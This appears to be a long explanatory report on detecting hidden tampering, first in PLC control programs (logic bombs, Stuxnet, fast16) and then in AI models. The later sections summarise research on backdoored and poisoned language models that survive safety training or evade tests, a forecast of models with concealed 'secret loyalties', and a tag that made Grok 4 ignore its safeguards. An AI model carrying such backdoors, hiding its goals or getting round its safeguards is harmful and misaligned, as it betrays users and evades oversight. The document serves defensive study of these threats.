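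The number of cycles is another difficulty. In a toy example, a signal has a red lamp and a green lamp that must never be lit together. The program starts with only the red lamp lit. In every cycle, it switches which lamp is lit and adds one to a counter. The engineer also left in a bulb test that lights both lamps when the counter equals 1,000,000.

If a cycle takes 100 milliseconds, the fault appears after nearly 28 hours. A test of 1,000 cycles takes 100 seconds and passes. It passes on every repetition too, because the counter starts again from zero. A model checker that searches only the first 1,000 cycles also finds nothing, however cleverly it treats the inputs. (Searching a fixed number of cycles is called bounded model checking.)

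A method called k-induction can cover an unlimited number of cycles. The letter k stands for some small number of cycles, and the tool has to establish two things:

- Starting from switch-on, the rule holds for the first k cycles.
- Whenever k cycles in a row obey the rule, the next cycle obeys it as well.

If both are true, the rule holds in every cycle. It holds in the first k cycles, so it holds in cycle k + 1. It then holds in cycles 2 through k + 1, so it holds in cycle k + 2, and so on.

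For the signal, k = 1 is enough. The first cycle after switch-on is good. For the other part of the proof, the tool considers any good cycle with any counter reading, and the solver finds one that leads to a bad cycle, with the counter at 999,999 and only one lamp lit. It finds this by arithmetic, without stepping through a million cycles. The tool cannot complete the proof, and the engineer learns which counter value prevented it.

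Without the bulb test, both parts of the proof succeed. If at most one lamp is lit before a swap, at most one is lit after it, whatever the counter's value.

The method can also fail on a safe program. Suppose the bulb test is still there, but the counter returns to zero whenever it reaches 500,000, so the lamps are never lit together. The second part of the proof still fails, because it covers every counter reading, including 999,999, which this program can never reach.

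| Version of the program | Test of 1,000 cycles | k-induction with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bulb test at 1,000,000 | Passes | No proof |
| No bulb test | Passes | Proof for every cycle |
| Bulb test at 1,000,000, but the counter returns to zero at 500,000 | Passes | No proof, although the program is safe |

For the last version, a larger k would help only once k reached about half a million. It is much easier to prove first that the counter never passes 500,000 and then use that fact in the main proof. Tools can sometimes find such facts automatically. When they can't, they report the result as unknown, and an engineer has to look further.

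### An early verifier and its 14 steps

Engineers were using formal verification (mathematical proof about programs, including model checking) well before anyone applied it to ladder logic bombs. *SoK* describes it as a long-standing defence against changes to control logic. *A Trusted Safety Verifier for Process Controller Code* (McLaughlin, Zonouz and colleagues, 2014) presents an early system designed with attackers in mind. A small computer between the plant's network and the PLC intercepted each new program, checked it against safety rules the plant's engineers had written, such as a maximum motor speed, and let it through only if it passed.

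This computer's position matters because Stuxnet's replacement library inserted code as the workstation wrote to the PLC. A check on the workstation could have approved a clean program just before the library added the code. A device further along the cable receives what the workstation actually sends.

In a demonstration, the researchers altered a traffic-light program so that both directions turned green after one correct round. The verifier found the violation, gave the timer values that led to it, and identified the instruction responsible.

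The verifier limited the length of its search, however. For the traffic lights, building the graph of possible states for 14 steps took two minutes on a desktop computer and 17 minutes on the small one. McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledged that an attack could count to 15 before doing any harm. They suggested that the verifier could also reject any program able to produce more than 14 different outputs in a row, with a higher limit where the plant needed one. By their count, Stuxnet's rotor code went through only three different outputs, so a 14-step search would have been long enough. But they had not tried the verifier on that code because they were still trying to get a readable copy.

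The verifier also offered no protection against forged sensor data, altered firmware or an insider with physical access to the equipment.

### ESBMC-LLB

*Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs Using ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, July 2026) presents ESBMC-LLB, a tool that removes the limit on the number of cycles. The tool uses k-induction to prove that a program contains no bomb of the kinds it covers, and bounded model checking to find the trigger if there is one. An engineer would run it before loading a program onto a PLC.

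ESBMC-LLB looks for two kinds of harm. One is a program that never finishes its scan cycle, so the PLC stops controlling the plant. Real PLCs have a watchdog timer that aborts a cycle when it takes too long, and ESBMC-LLB adds a rule to its model that sets an equivalent limit. The other is a false output that breaks a safety rule, such as one that forbids two machines from running at once.

The researchers tested the tool on four collections of programs:

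| Collection | Malicious programs found |
|---|---|
| Public set based on a simple water tank | 30 of 30 |
| Programs that the researchers generated themselves | 155 of 155 |
| Public set based on a water treatment plant, first release | 149 of 150 |
| The same set, later version with nonlinear arithmetic | 73 of 150 |

The results in the top three rows look close to perfect and include no false alarms. The tool analyzed each water-tank program in less than a second, recovered the trigger of every bomb among them, and proved 29 of the 30 legitimate programs safe. The other one was also safe, but the tool reported it as unknown, for much the same reason as the signal whose counter returns to zero.

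There are good reasons not to expect the same success in a working plant. *Detection of Ladder Logic Bombs in PLC Control Programs* (Iacobelli, Rinieri and colleagues, 2024) introduced the water-tank set, one of the first public collections of its kind. All its programs model the same simple process. *Static analysis for Ladder Logic Bombs (LLB) detection in Programmable Logic Controllers* (Miranda and Hayashi, 2026) reports that software could sort the same 60 programs with about 97 per cent accuracy by counting simple features such as loops and comparisons. Three measures alone, the length of the program's text and its numbers of constants and assignments, worked equally well. Such counts don't capture what a program does, so their success suggests that the malicious programs in the set differ from the legitimate ones in obvious ways. Miranda and Hayashi also warn against generalising from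 such a small collection.

The figure of 149 out of 150 also depends on a mode that Dantas and colleagues added to the tool, which approximates whatever it cannot translate exactly. The original tool rejected about 95 per cent of the programs for the water treatment plant because they use decimal numbers and other features it couldn't handle. In the strict mode, which leaves such parts out, the tool found 75 of the 150. The approximate mode also raised one false alarm on the water-tank set. The researchers describe the 149 as evidence that their method works from start to finish on a realistic collection, and say it does not show success on a hard problem.

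Another weakness is that the bombs in both public sets all stop the PLC from finishing its cycle, whereas Stuxnet left the PLCs at Natanz cycling while they sent damaging commands or held valves shut. The evidence that ESBMC-LLB can find false outputs, which more closely resemble Stuxnet's sabotage, comes from programs that the researchers wrote or generated, including one in which two machines that must never run together both switch on. Those programs are a less independent test than the public sets.

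### Where PLC-Defuser does better

The bottom row of the table is the most informative. In the later version of the water treatment set, some of the bombs contain nonlinear arithmetic, in which a program multiplies changing values together. ESBMC-LLB still found all 50 bombs that depended on a timer. Of the 100 with other triggers it found only 23, because the solver ran out of time. Dantas and colleagues tried a different solver and other settings, and the problem remained. (Neural networks, which combine huge numbers of multiplications with other nonlinear steps, make such proofs harder still.)

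A plant could treat any program without a completed proof as unapproved. That would be safer than treating a timeout as a pass, but engineers would also have to examine legitimate programs that the solver couldn't finish proving. This might be impractical at a plant with many complicated programs.

In *PLC-Defuser*, Rinieri, Iacobelli and colleagues (2026) avoid much of the difficulty by searching in a different order. Their tool first maps the routes a program can take through its conditions and marks the conditions that could be triggers, which it can do from the program's structure without solving the nonlinear formula. It then uses model checking to find out whether any of the marked conditions sets off something harmful. On their set of 150 malicious and 150 legitimate programs for a simplified water treatment plant, they report no false alarms and an average time of under half a second.

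Dantas and colleagues concede that PLC-Defuser handles nonlinear programs better than their own tool, ESBMC-LLB. The Bologna group that created PLC-Defuser also built and published both public sets of test programs, which were the only programs from outside Dantas's team used to test ESBMC-LLB.

PLC-Defuser checks only what it first recognises as a possible trigger, so a clean result does not prove that no bomb exists. To test this weakness, Dantas and colleagues used five versions of one bomb, written differently but with the same behaviour. A simple pattern-matching program detected one version, and ESBMC-LLB detected all five. The pattern-matcher was their own stand-in for PLC-Defuser, which they did not run. The result supports the general point that pattern-matching is easier to evade than proof, but it does not show how well PLC-Defuser would have done.

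The two tools fail on different programs, which is a reason to use both. Neither protects the program or its data on the network. In *Full stack industrial control systems security*, Rinieri (2026) therefore presents PLC-Defuser as one part of a larger defence that also encrypts the traffic of old industrial equipment and checks its certificates.

### What a proof depends on

A proof covers only what is in the prover's model. Dantas and colleagues found that their earlier tool had missed the bombs in the water-tank set because the malicious logic was inside function blocks. The tool had included the blocks in its model but left out the code inside them, so the malicious and legitimate programs looked practically identical and no rule could have distinguished them. Adding the contents of the blocks to the model took about 240 lines of new code. The Python developers who could not see inside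 a function had missed the malicious behaviour for the same reason.

Even in strict mode, ESBMC-LLB leaves out the parts of a program that it cannot translate. A proof about the rest would not rule out a logic bomb in the omitted parts, so an engineer needs to know what they are.

For a model checker to find a harmful change, the change must also break a rule that someone has written down. If an intruder deletes row 2 of the pump program instead of row 3, the pump no longer stops when the pool runs dry, and may burn out. The rule about the full tank still holds, and the model checker will correctly prove it. The checker can find the change only if an engineer has added another rule, that the pump is off whenever the pool sensor is dry.

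That rule takes a minute to write, but writing rules for a large plant is much harder because the engineers have to foresee each way a program could do damage. A limit on motor speed is an obvious rule, and Stuxnet's command to spin the rotors too fast would have broken it. The overpressure attack did its damage through gas in the pipes, so a useful rule would have had to connect the valves with the number of centrifuges cut off and the time elapsed. A bomb that only collects information might break no safety rule. Dantas and colleagues accept that their tool cannot find a bomb that lets every cycle finish and obeys every stated rule.

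Finally, ESBMC-LLB's guarantees depend on three assumptions: the attacker cannot alter the verifier or its rules, the translation from control logic to formula is accurate, and the tool receives the program that the PLC will run. If an engineer at Natanz had read a program back through Stuxnet's library and given it to a model checker, the tool would have examined the plant's original program and might well have proved it safe.

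To address the problem of unwritten rules, Dantas and colleagues suggest a tool, which they have not yet built, to check whether a suspect program produces the same outputs as a trusted version in every cycle. The tool would flag any difference, so nobody would have to predict the harm. But the plant would need a version that it had good reason to trust, for example from the central store of approved programs that Govil and colleagues proposed.

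## Comparing a controller's program with a trusted copy

Comparing the running program with an approved copy reveals any added or deleted row, so it needs no safety rules, unlike model checking.

Plants need this check because a PLC may accept any control logic it receives. Govil and colleagues tested a Rockwell controller that rejected wrongly signed firmware but accepted any control logic without checking its source.

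### The central logic store

Govil and colleagues wanted a defence that plants could add without replacing their PLCs. With redesigned PLCs, they note, the problem would be trivial, because a PLC could demand a password or a digital signature before accepting a program. For existing equipment they proposed a central store of the latest approved program for every PLC in the plant. It works as follows:

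1. An engineer who changes a PLC's program submits the new version to the store, names the PLC and logs in with personal credentials.
2. At intervals, someone reads the running program from the PLC with the manufacturer's programming software and saves it as text.
3. A tool finds the approved version in the store and compares the two texts.
4. If they match, the check is over. If they differ, the tool displays the differences.
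5. A person inspects the differences and decides what they mean. If they look like an attack, the person raises an alarm. If the PLC has a newer version that nobody submitted, the person updates the store, provided the change was authorised. Otherwise the person loads the approved version back onto the PLC.

If someone deleted row 3 of the pump program, step 4 would show one missing row. In a program with hundreds of rows, this comparison saves a lot of reading, but someone still has to understand why the missing row matters. Experiments by Braz and colleagues showed that a reader can miss a problem even in a short list of changes.

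An engineer who can't work out what a new row does can still use the store to answer an easier question: who added the row, and did anyone approve it? If nobody approved it, the row is suspicious whatever its purpose.

If someone at step 5 mistakes a bomb for a colleague's unrecorded update and copies it into the store, every later comparison will pass. Govil and colleagues built the comparison tool, but they give no figures for how often it, or the people using it, caught a bomb.

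They also considered watching the plant's network for new programs being sent to a PLC. Existing programming software adds nothing to its messages to prove who sent them, so a monitor would have to rely on the sender's network address, which an attacker can forge. It would also miss programs loaded from a laptop plugged directly into the PLC.

### A clean copy and a complete record

A match is reassuring only if the trusted copy is clean, the record of authorised changes is complete, the attacker does not control the path by which the engineer reads the PLC, and the PLC runs the program that the engineer reads. Govil and colleagues assumed some of these conditions by excluding attackers who work at the plant, control the operator's computer or alter network traffic.

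Stuxnet shows how a trusted copy can be bad from the beginning. Its earliest known version could travel in a Siemens project file, the kind of file a plant archives. According to Langner, opening the file in the Siemens programming software infected the computer. A plant that had archived such a file as its trusted copy could therefore have infected a clean workstation by opening it for the comparison.

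A login on the store would not have prevented this, because it identifies who submitted a file but does not check whether the file is clean. Langner argues that the attackers reached Natanz through contractors, who were allowed to connect their laptops to the plant's equipment but had weaker security than the plant. Contractors also write many of the programs that a plant later treats as authorised.

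Contractors can also make the record of changes incomplete. In announcing his own comparison tool, Langner mentions that they sometimes change a PLC without reporting it, and that accidental or unreported changes had already caused costly stoppages. He counts finding such changes as an extra benefit of the tool. But if a contractor adjusts a timer every few weeks and tells nobody, the plant's engineers will keep seeing differences that turn out to be harmless, and they may well approve a logic bomb without much thought.

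### Reading the PLC from a clean computer

On a workstation infected with Stuxnet, whose replaced library falsified the listing, step 3 of the store's procedure would have found no difference.

The comparison works from a clean workstation because Stuxnet did its filtering on the Windows computer, not in the PLC. Langner prints a screenshot from the Siemens programming software showing the rotor attack's instructions at the top of the PLC's main program. He adds that reloading all the PLCs with legitimate code from clean computers would have removed the attack.

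This remedy assumes that the PLC returns what is in its memory. Altered firmware might return something else, so the firmware signature check also protects any comparison of control logic.

Langner turned the idea of a separate reading path into a product, the Controller Integrity Checker, launched on 6 December 2010 (Chemical Facility Security News, *Langner Introduces New ICS Malware Mitigation Tool*, 2010). The checker communicated with Siemens PLCs through its own driver, so a compromised Siemens library could not hide a change from it. It could check each PLC as often as once a minute, and licences started at 29 euros per controller. But it reported only what had changed since its previous run. If Stuxnet had infected a PLC before the first run, the tool would have treated the infected program as normal.

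Langner had a low opinion of most other products that claimed to stop attacks like Stuxnet:

- Antivirus software looks for known malware, and nobody had seen this program before.
- Disconnecting the plant from outside networks did not help, because contractors carried infected computers inside.
- Security patches were slow or missing. Siemens took two years to fix one of the flaws that Stuxnet had used. In late 2013 it still had no fix for the replaced library or the overwritten sensor readings.
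- He called the idea of detecting such attacks in network traffic "completely unvalidated".

Langner's own laboratory results suggest that the last of these judgements is a little harsh. A monitoring computer infected with Stuxnet queried the PLCs every five seconds for data that only Stuxnet had put there. He says that a specialist who recorded this traffic could not have missed it, and that the plant's staff would have realised within hours that something was wrong if they had analysed it thoroughly. But they would have needed a reason to examine the traffic.

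In *How to Hijack a Controller* (2011), Langner called signed control logic the most effective prevention. With it, a PLC would refuse any program without a valid signature from the plant. He described tools that detect and report changes as cheaper but weaker, a ranking that went against his commercial interest because he was selling one of those tools.

If an engineer had signed the finished program on a separate, clean computer before Stuxnet's library added its code, a PLC that checked signatures would have rejected the altered version. But if the infected workstation had held the signing key, the attackers might have been able to sign their own additions, much as they signed a Windows driver with Realtek's key.

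### When the PLC runs something other than its listing

A clean workstation can still show the wrong program if the PLC stores two versions of it. On 31 March 2022, CISA (2022), the US government's cybersecurity agency, announced two warnings about Rockwell products. One of them, *Rockwell Automation Logix Controllers*, explains that Rockwell's programming software writes a program's readable code to one place and the compiled code, which the PLC executes, to another. An attacker who can modify programs can change one without changing the other.

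Suppose this happened to the pump controller. The central store and the readable program on the PLC have the same three rows, but the compiled code has only the first two. The comparison shows no difference, and the tank overflows. A clean workstation doesn't help, because the misleading version is on the PLC itself.

CISA gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and listed 17 affected lines of controllers, including the ControlLogix 5570 series. Govil and colleagues used a model from that series. Their comparison tool worked on exported text, so it would have checked the readable version. CISA knew of no public attack code that specifically targeted the flaw.

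The main remedy is to recompile the program and reload it, which replaces whatever compiled code was on the PLC. CISA then advises turning the physical mode switch to "Run", which NIST also recommends. If that is impractical, CISA suggests monitoring the controller's change log and using Rockwell's tools for detecting changes. Some models also support a protocol that helps block unauthorised connections.

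Recompiling removes a hidden alteration but doesn't show whether there was one. To find out, plant operators would have to compare the existing compiled code with a trusted compiled copy before overwriting it.

The remedy also depends on the security of the workstation that compiles the program. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Vulnerabilities in Rockwell Automation Logix Controllers* (2022) describes a related flaw that could let someone with administrator access to the workstation insert malicious code during compilation without the user's knowledge. Recompiling on a compromised workstation could put back the code the engineer was trying to remove, and a signature added afterwards would cover that code too.

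In April 2026, Rockwell Automation added another affected product to its notice *Logix Controllers May Allow for Unauthorized Code Injection* (2022). The revised notice still listed "No" under "Corrected" and "Yes" under "Workaround".

### fast16: a correct file and wrong results

Another sabotage program, fast16, altered engineering calculations instead of machinery. It shows how a file can pass a check while the computer runs something else. Its main parts date from July and August 2005. The first public analysis, SentinelLABS's *fast16*, appeared in April 2026.

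The name fast16 had been public since 2017, when a group known as the Shadow Brokers leaked tools from the US National Security Agency. One leaked file listed programs that the agency's operators might come across on a target's computer, and the entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that someone uploaded a copy to VirusTotal in October 2017, and that Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, found it there in 2019 but could not work out what it did. He and a colleague, Vitaly Kamluk, eventually worked it out with the help of AI. Even then, only one antivirus engine on VirusTotal flagged the file, and without much confidence.

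fast16 installed a driver between a computer's disk and the programs that read from it. When the computer loaded certain simulation software, the driver altered parts of the calculating code on its way into memory. The altered code then ran, while the program file on the disk stayed as the manufacturer had made it.

Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) identified two of the targeted programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. Engineers use both for ordinary work such as simulating car crashes, and a test on a simulated crash would have given the right answer, because fast16 interfered only with full-scale simulations of high explosives. It also waited until the simulated material passed a density that uranium can exceed only in an imploding nuclear weapon, then lowered values such as the pressure. Reversemode's independent analysis, *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, also found that the code left results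 alone until a simulation had progressed far enough.

The physicist David Albright, who also studied Stuxnet's effects at Natanz, told Zetter that the timing, the access needed and the focus on uranium point to Iran's nuclear weapons programme as the target. Zetter reports evidence that the United States, Israel or an ally created fast16. No victim has come forward, although the entry in the leaked file suggests that someone used it.

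An engineer who distrusted the results could have tried several checks:

- **Hashing the program file.** On a clean computer, the hash of the file from the disk would have matched the manufacturer's, because the file was intact. On the infected computer, the outcome would have depended on whether the driver also altered the copy that the hashing tool read.
- **Reinstalling the software.** The driver would have altered the new copy the next time it loaded. Symantec found changes tailored to as many as ten versions of the software, and the attackers had added support for one older version after a newer one. Perhaps the users blamed the software and went back to an earlier release, which the attackers then targeted too. Symantec treats this as anecdotal evidence.
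- **Repeating the calculation on another computer.** SentinelLABS points out that a separate system would have exposed the error. But fast16 copied itself to other computers on the same network, so a second computer might well have given the same wrong answer. The engineers would then have had more confidence in it.

The second computer had to be independent of the first. Fast16's makers designed it not to leave the target's network, so a computer elsewhere would have given the correct result. It also did not install itself where it found any of 18 security products, so a computer on the same network with one of those products might have given a different result from the rest.

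It isn't clear how noticeable the false results were. Albright thinks that a reduction of 1 to 5 per cent would not have seemed unusual to engineers. Symantec's analysis describes much larger reductions at the extreme, and its researchers think an expert might have noticed that the altered values no longer fitted the others. Both could be right, because most of the reductions grew gradually as the simulated material became denser, so a run that ended soon after the tampering began would have shown only a small drop.

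Nobody knows how much harm fast16 did. SentinelLABS suggested that errors of this kind could damage real equipment or even contribute to a catastrophe. Albright doubts that faulty results reached any physical device and expects the main harm was wasted time and low morale. That seems more likely for a programme getting discouraging answers, since its engineers would have kept revising the design instead of building it.

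A useful check for this kind of tampering must cover more than the program file. Symantec recommends that organisations regularly list the drivers loaded on each computer and investigate any that are unsigned or unfamiliar.

### What plants do now

Recent attacks on American plants have been much cruder than Stuxnet or fast16, and comparing a controller's program with a trusted copy works well against them. The most detailed public account is the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory written with six other US agencies in April and updated in July. The attackers found PLCs that their owners had connected directly to the internet. They used the manufacturers' programming software on rented servers to copy the project files from the PLCs, then changed or deleted parts of the logic.

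Some of the changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe condition without warning to the operators. At one site, the attackers loaded a program that retained the logic for running the process but added logic to override the instructions that kept it within safe limits. The plant could have kept running much as before until the process reached one of those limits.

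Because the attackers worked from their own servers, an engineer at the plant's workstation would probably have received an accurate listing of the controller's program. Comparing it with a trusted copy would have shown the additions immediately, if the comparison covered the code inside reusable modules, which Rockwell calls Add-On Instructions. The attackers had altered some of these modules. Govil and colleagues hid one of their test logic bombs in such a module in 2017, and in July 2026 the agencies added guidance on finding malicious changes in them.

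When CISA (2026) announced the July update, its recommendations included strictly controlling network access to PLCs and checking the project files running on them for unauthorised changes. In its advisory, the FBI also tells owners of Rockwell devices to set the mode switch to "Run". This costs nothing, but the plant's own engineers must then walk to the PLC to change its program.

A change log is less disruptive. It can show that someone altered a program on a night when no engineer was working, which may be enough to start an investigation. But its usefulness depends on someone reading it and on how good the plant's record of authorised work is.

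Signed control logic has arrived more slowly than Langner hoped. In 2011 he thought manufacturers could implement it easily and would welcome the chance to replace millions of controllers. Rockwell's uncorrected notice suggests that many plants still depend on workarounds. Blocking unauthorised connections to a PLC helps, but it protects less well than signed logic because an infected workstation may have an authorised connection.

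An independent sensor works even when every check on the program fails. A level gauge with its own alarm would warn the pump's operators of a full tank whatever program the PLC was running. The gauge's settings must be independent as well as its wiring, which was not the case for the pressure controllers at Natanz. Langner warns that safety systems often run on the same hardware as ordinary controllers and were never designed to withstand a cyberattack.

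Nobody seems to have published how many plants use any of these measures, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. In a campaign that began in November 2023, attackers linked to Iran compromised at least 75 devices and replaced the valid ladder logic with their own. The FBI's advisory says this malicious code "continues to be observed to date". If some of it is still on the original devices, their owners have gone more than two years without comparing the running program with a good copy.

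## Finding a hidden change in model weights without a trusted copy

A plant with a good copy of its pump program can find a deleted row in minutes by comparing the two versions, but many people who use AI models have nothing to compare them with. A company that downloads a fine-tuned model from a public website may have only that file. If the tampering happened during training, the developer also lacks a clean copy, because its approved version contains the change. Both can still examine the weights or search for harmful behaviour.

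Reading model weights fails for a different reason than reading ladder logic does. The teams in the 2017 contest at least had the malicious rows on their screens. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares a backdoor to a conditional instruction that the model has learned. An engineer could point to such an instruction as a row in a ladder diagram, but training can spread it over a great many weights that also contribute to ordinary answers, and the trigger and payload can't be read from any one of them.

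Even knowing where some of the change lies may not help much in removing it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports experiments with small models that located weights whose changes revealed the trigger. Restoring all of those weights to their original values left the backdoor working on 97 per cent of the prompts that contained the trigger. The rest of the network was enough to sustain the behaviour, whereas deleting a malicious row from a PLC program removes whatever that row did.

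### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on AI integrity into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker. They expect some forms to be much harder to find than others:

| Attack | What the model does | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Performs worse or wastes computing power | Fairly easy, through benchmarks and performance monitoring |
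| Subversion by ideological bias | Slants its answers on political topics | Fairly easy, because repeated questions bring the bias out |
| Subversion by a basic backdoor | Misbehaves only when a trigger appears | Harder, because it can stay dormant during testing |
| Subversion by a secret loyalty | Works towards the attacker's goals in many situations, with no trigger | Hardest, because the model would conceal what it was doing |

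The bottom row was a forecast. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness and independence for what that row describes, but might soon acquire them.

Banerjee and Aarne cite Stuxnet in reply to an imagined sceptic who doubts that anyone would invest much in sabotaging AI. They agree that such attacks are unlikely at present capability levels, because they see no urgent race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), and AI is not yet instrumental in developing weapons. But states have sabotaged military technology, as with Stuxnet, and also critical infrastructure. Banerjee and Aarne find it plausible that AI will become central to weapons and come to resemble critical infrastructure, and they would then expect states to sabotage it.

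This estimate covers only sabotage. For attacks on AI integrity in general, they rate states as the most likely attackers. The estimate also depends on political and military conditions that could change within months, so it may soon be out of date.

Stuxnet weakens the case that sabotage is the easier kind of change to find. It made the plant perform worse, but the operators' monitoring didn't reveal this because the readings were false. In a separate post, Banerjee concedes that an attack on an AI model might similarly lower its performance in real use without lowering its benchmark scores. Crude damage to the weights should show up as a sudden jump in the error that developers record with each checkpoint, but Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if some developers were moving too fast to look.

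Banerjee also knows of few public cases of one state sabotaging another's technology, and suspects that the most successful operations never become public. The program fast16 supports that suspicion, since nobody publicly explained it for two decades.

### How often random tests miss a trigger

Suppose testers send a model random prompts, each with probability p of containing the trigger. If the tests are independent, the probability that all n of them miss the trigger is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For a trigger that appears in one prompt in a million, the probability that 100,000 tests all miss it is 0.999999<sup>100,000</sup>, or about 90 per cent.

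| How often the trigger turns up | Chance that 100,000 tests all miss it | Tests needed for a 95 per cent chance of hitting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt in 10,000 | 0.005 per cent | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37 per cent | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 90 per cent | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 99.99 per cent | 3 billion |

A clean result from 100,000 tests gives 95 per cent confidence only that the trigger turns up in fewer than about one prompt in 33,000. A popular service might answer ten million prompts a day, so a trigger that turns up in one prompt in a million would still go off about ten times daily. An attacker who can get text into a prompt can also set off the trigger deliberately.

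The calculation assumes that testers recognise the harm when it appears, but a security flaw in one line of generated code looks like an ordinary mistake. Passing the tests is even weaker evidence if the model can recognise when it is being tested.

Attackers face a trade-off in choosing how common a backdoor's trigger should be. Banerjee and Aarne open with an imagined coding model that adds subtle flaws whenever it recognises American software. Banerjee doubts that this would go unnoticed, since a backdoor triggered so often could easily go off in testing before release. A backdoor triggered by one obscure phrase is easier to hide, but it affects only code that contains that phrase.

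Testers can do better than random prompts if they have the training data. Banerjee suggests running the whole dataset through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. If the model learned its trigger from poisoned examples, the test will include that trigger. This would take a lot of computing power and require a record of the data that nobody could have altered. Testers might also need to know what kind of misbehaviour to watch for. The method could still miss inductive backdoors, where the model arrives at a trigger by generalising from data that doesn't contain it.

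### Why model checking does not carry over

Model checking could cover every case for the pump program because the program was small and the engineer could state an exact rule. It can't do this for a language model, which is too large and has no exact rule to check against.

The rule "if the high sensor is wet, the pump is off" refers to two binary values. Nobody has a comparable formula for "the model never writes insecure code", let alone for "the model gives honest advice". An engineer could state a narrower rule, such as that the model never produces one particular sentence, but that requires knowing the payload in advance, and no list of such sentences would be complete.

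The next obstacle is the network's size. Even a solver that treats the inputs as unknowns must trace the calculation through the whole network. In a simple kind of network, each unit either passes a signal on or blocks it, so it can double the number of cases to consider. Three hundred units give up to 2<sup>300</sup> cases, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, and large language models have millions of units.

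Language models also use the kind of nonlinear arithmetic on which ESBMC-LLB often ran out of time. They relate the words in a prompt to each other by multiplying numbers calculated from one word by numbers calculated from another.

Researchers have proved limited facts about small networks, for example that slight changes to an image cannot change the label a network gives it. Such a proof would not rule out a backdoor, because a trigger does not have to be a slight change to a familiar input.

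### Backdoors that survive further training

Anthropic's 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues, tested whether later stages of training remove a backdoor introduced in an earlier one. The researchers trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared, and then to repeat a hostile sentence in one task or write code with security flaws in the other. Next, they applied the usual safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them that way.

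The backdoors survived. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) adds that adversarial training made them harder to detect. A likely reason is that this training taught the models to react only to the exact trigger.

Hubinger's team controlled the training, which an outsider would not. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) examined how many documents an outsider would have to get into a model's pretraining text. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger.

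One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text for a model with 13 billion weights. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the text, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share in fine-tuning, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

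Banerjee and Aarne take the figure of 250 to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. That may be right, but it extrapolates from 13 billion weights to far larger models. Gibberish is also a simple payload that any user would notice. A different backdoor, which switched the model's language, slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

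*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that such backdoors can survive a clean version of that later training in models of up to 4 billion weights, without showing up in capability tests.

A backdoor can arise without an attacker. Banerjee describes how the security researcher Pliny the Liberator, who also affected DeepSeek R1, seems to have accidentally created a backdoor in Grok 4. Grok 4's training data included many posts from the social network X that contained Pliny's published methods for getting round safeguards. A short tag associated with Pliny was then enough to make the model ignore its safeguards.

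### Getting a model to reproduce its trigger

There are too many possible triggers to find the right one by simple guessing. Khilar cites a public competition in which one family of search methods recovered about 16 per cent of the triggers, roughly as many as a method that picked sentences at random.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, found a shortcut. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples more strongly than the clean ones, and will often reproduce them. Their scanner uses this in four steps:

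1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no question after it, and let it write. Do this with 510 different settings.
2. Collect the fragments of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. Put each fragment in front of some ordinary questions and score the effect. A trigger tends to make the model process the fragment almost separately from the question, and its answer becomes both more predictable and very different from the usual one.
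4. Take the ten fragments with the best scores and check whether any of them changes the model's answers drastically.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When it missed a backdoor, the trigger usually had not stood out among the recurring fragments or had not reached the top ten.

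This is much better than guessing, though the test was favourable to the scanner. The researchers had made 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, and the largest had 14 billion weights. Thirteen clean models are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about one chance in 18 of flagging none of the 13. That error rate would produce a great many false alarms on a website that hosts many thousands of models.

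Step 4 also has the problem of unwritten rules. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the search to work without knowledge of the payload, but they used one score to recognise a fixed sentence and another, based on a tool that finds security flaws, to recognise insecure code. Recognising a backdoor that gave subtly bad medical advice would require a third score. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed responses and may miss other kinds of backdoor, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner also needs the model's files, so customers who can only send prompts to the model cannot use it.

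The trigger often doesn't have to be exact, which helps testers of every kind. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random parts of a trigger made of five tokens (words or word fragments), a single token set off the backdoor about half the time in their smallest models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could also work. If such variants made a one-in-a-million trigger 50 times as likely to turn up, the chance that 100,000 random tests all miss it would fall from 90 per cent to below 1 per cent.

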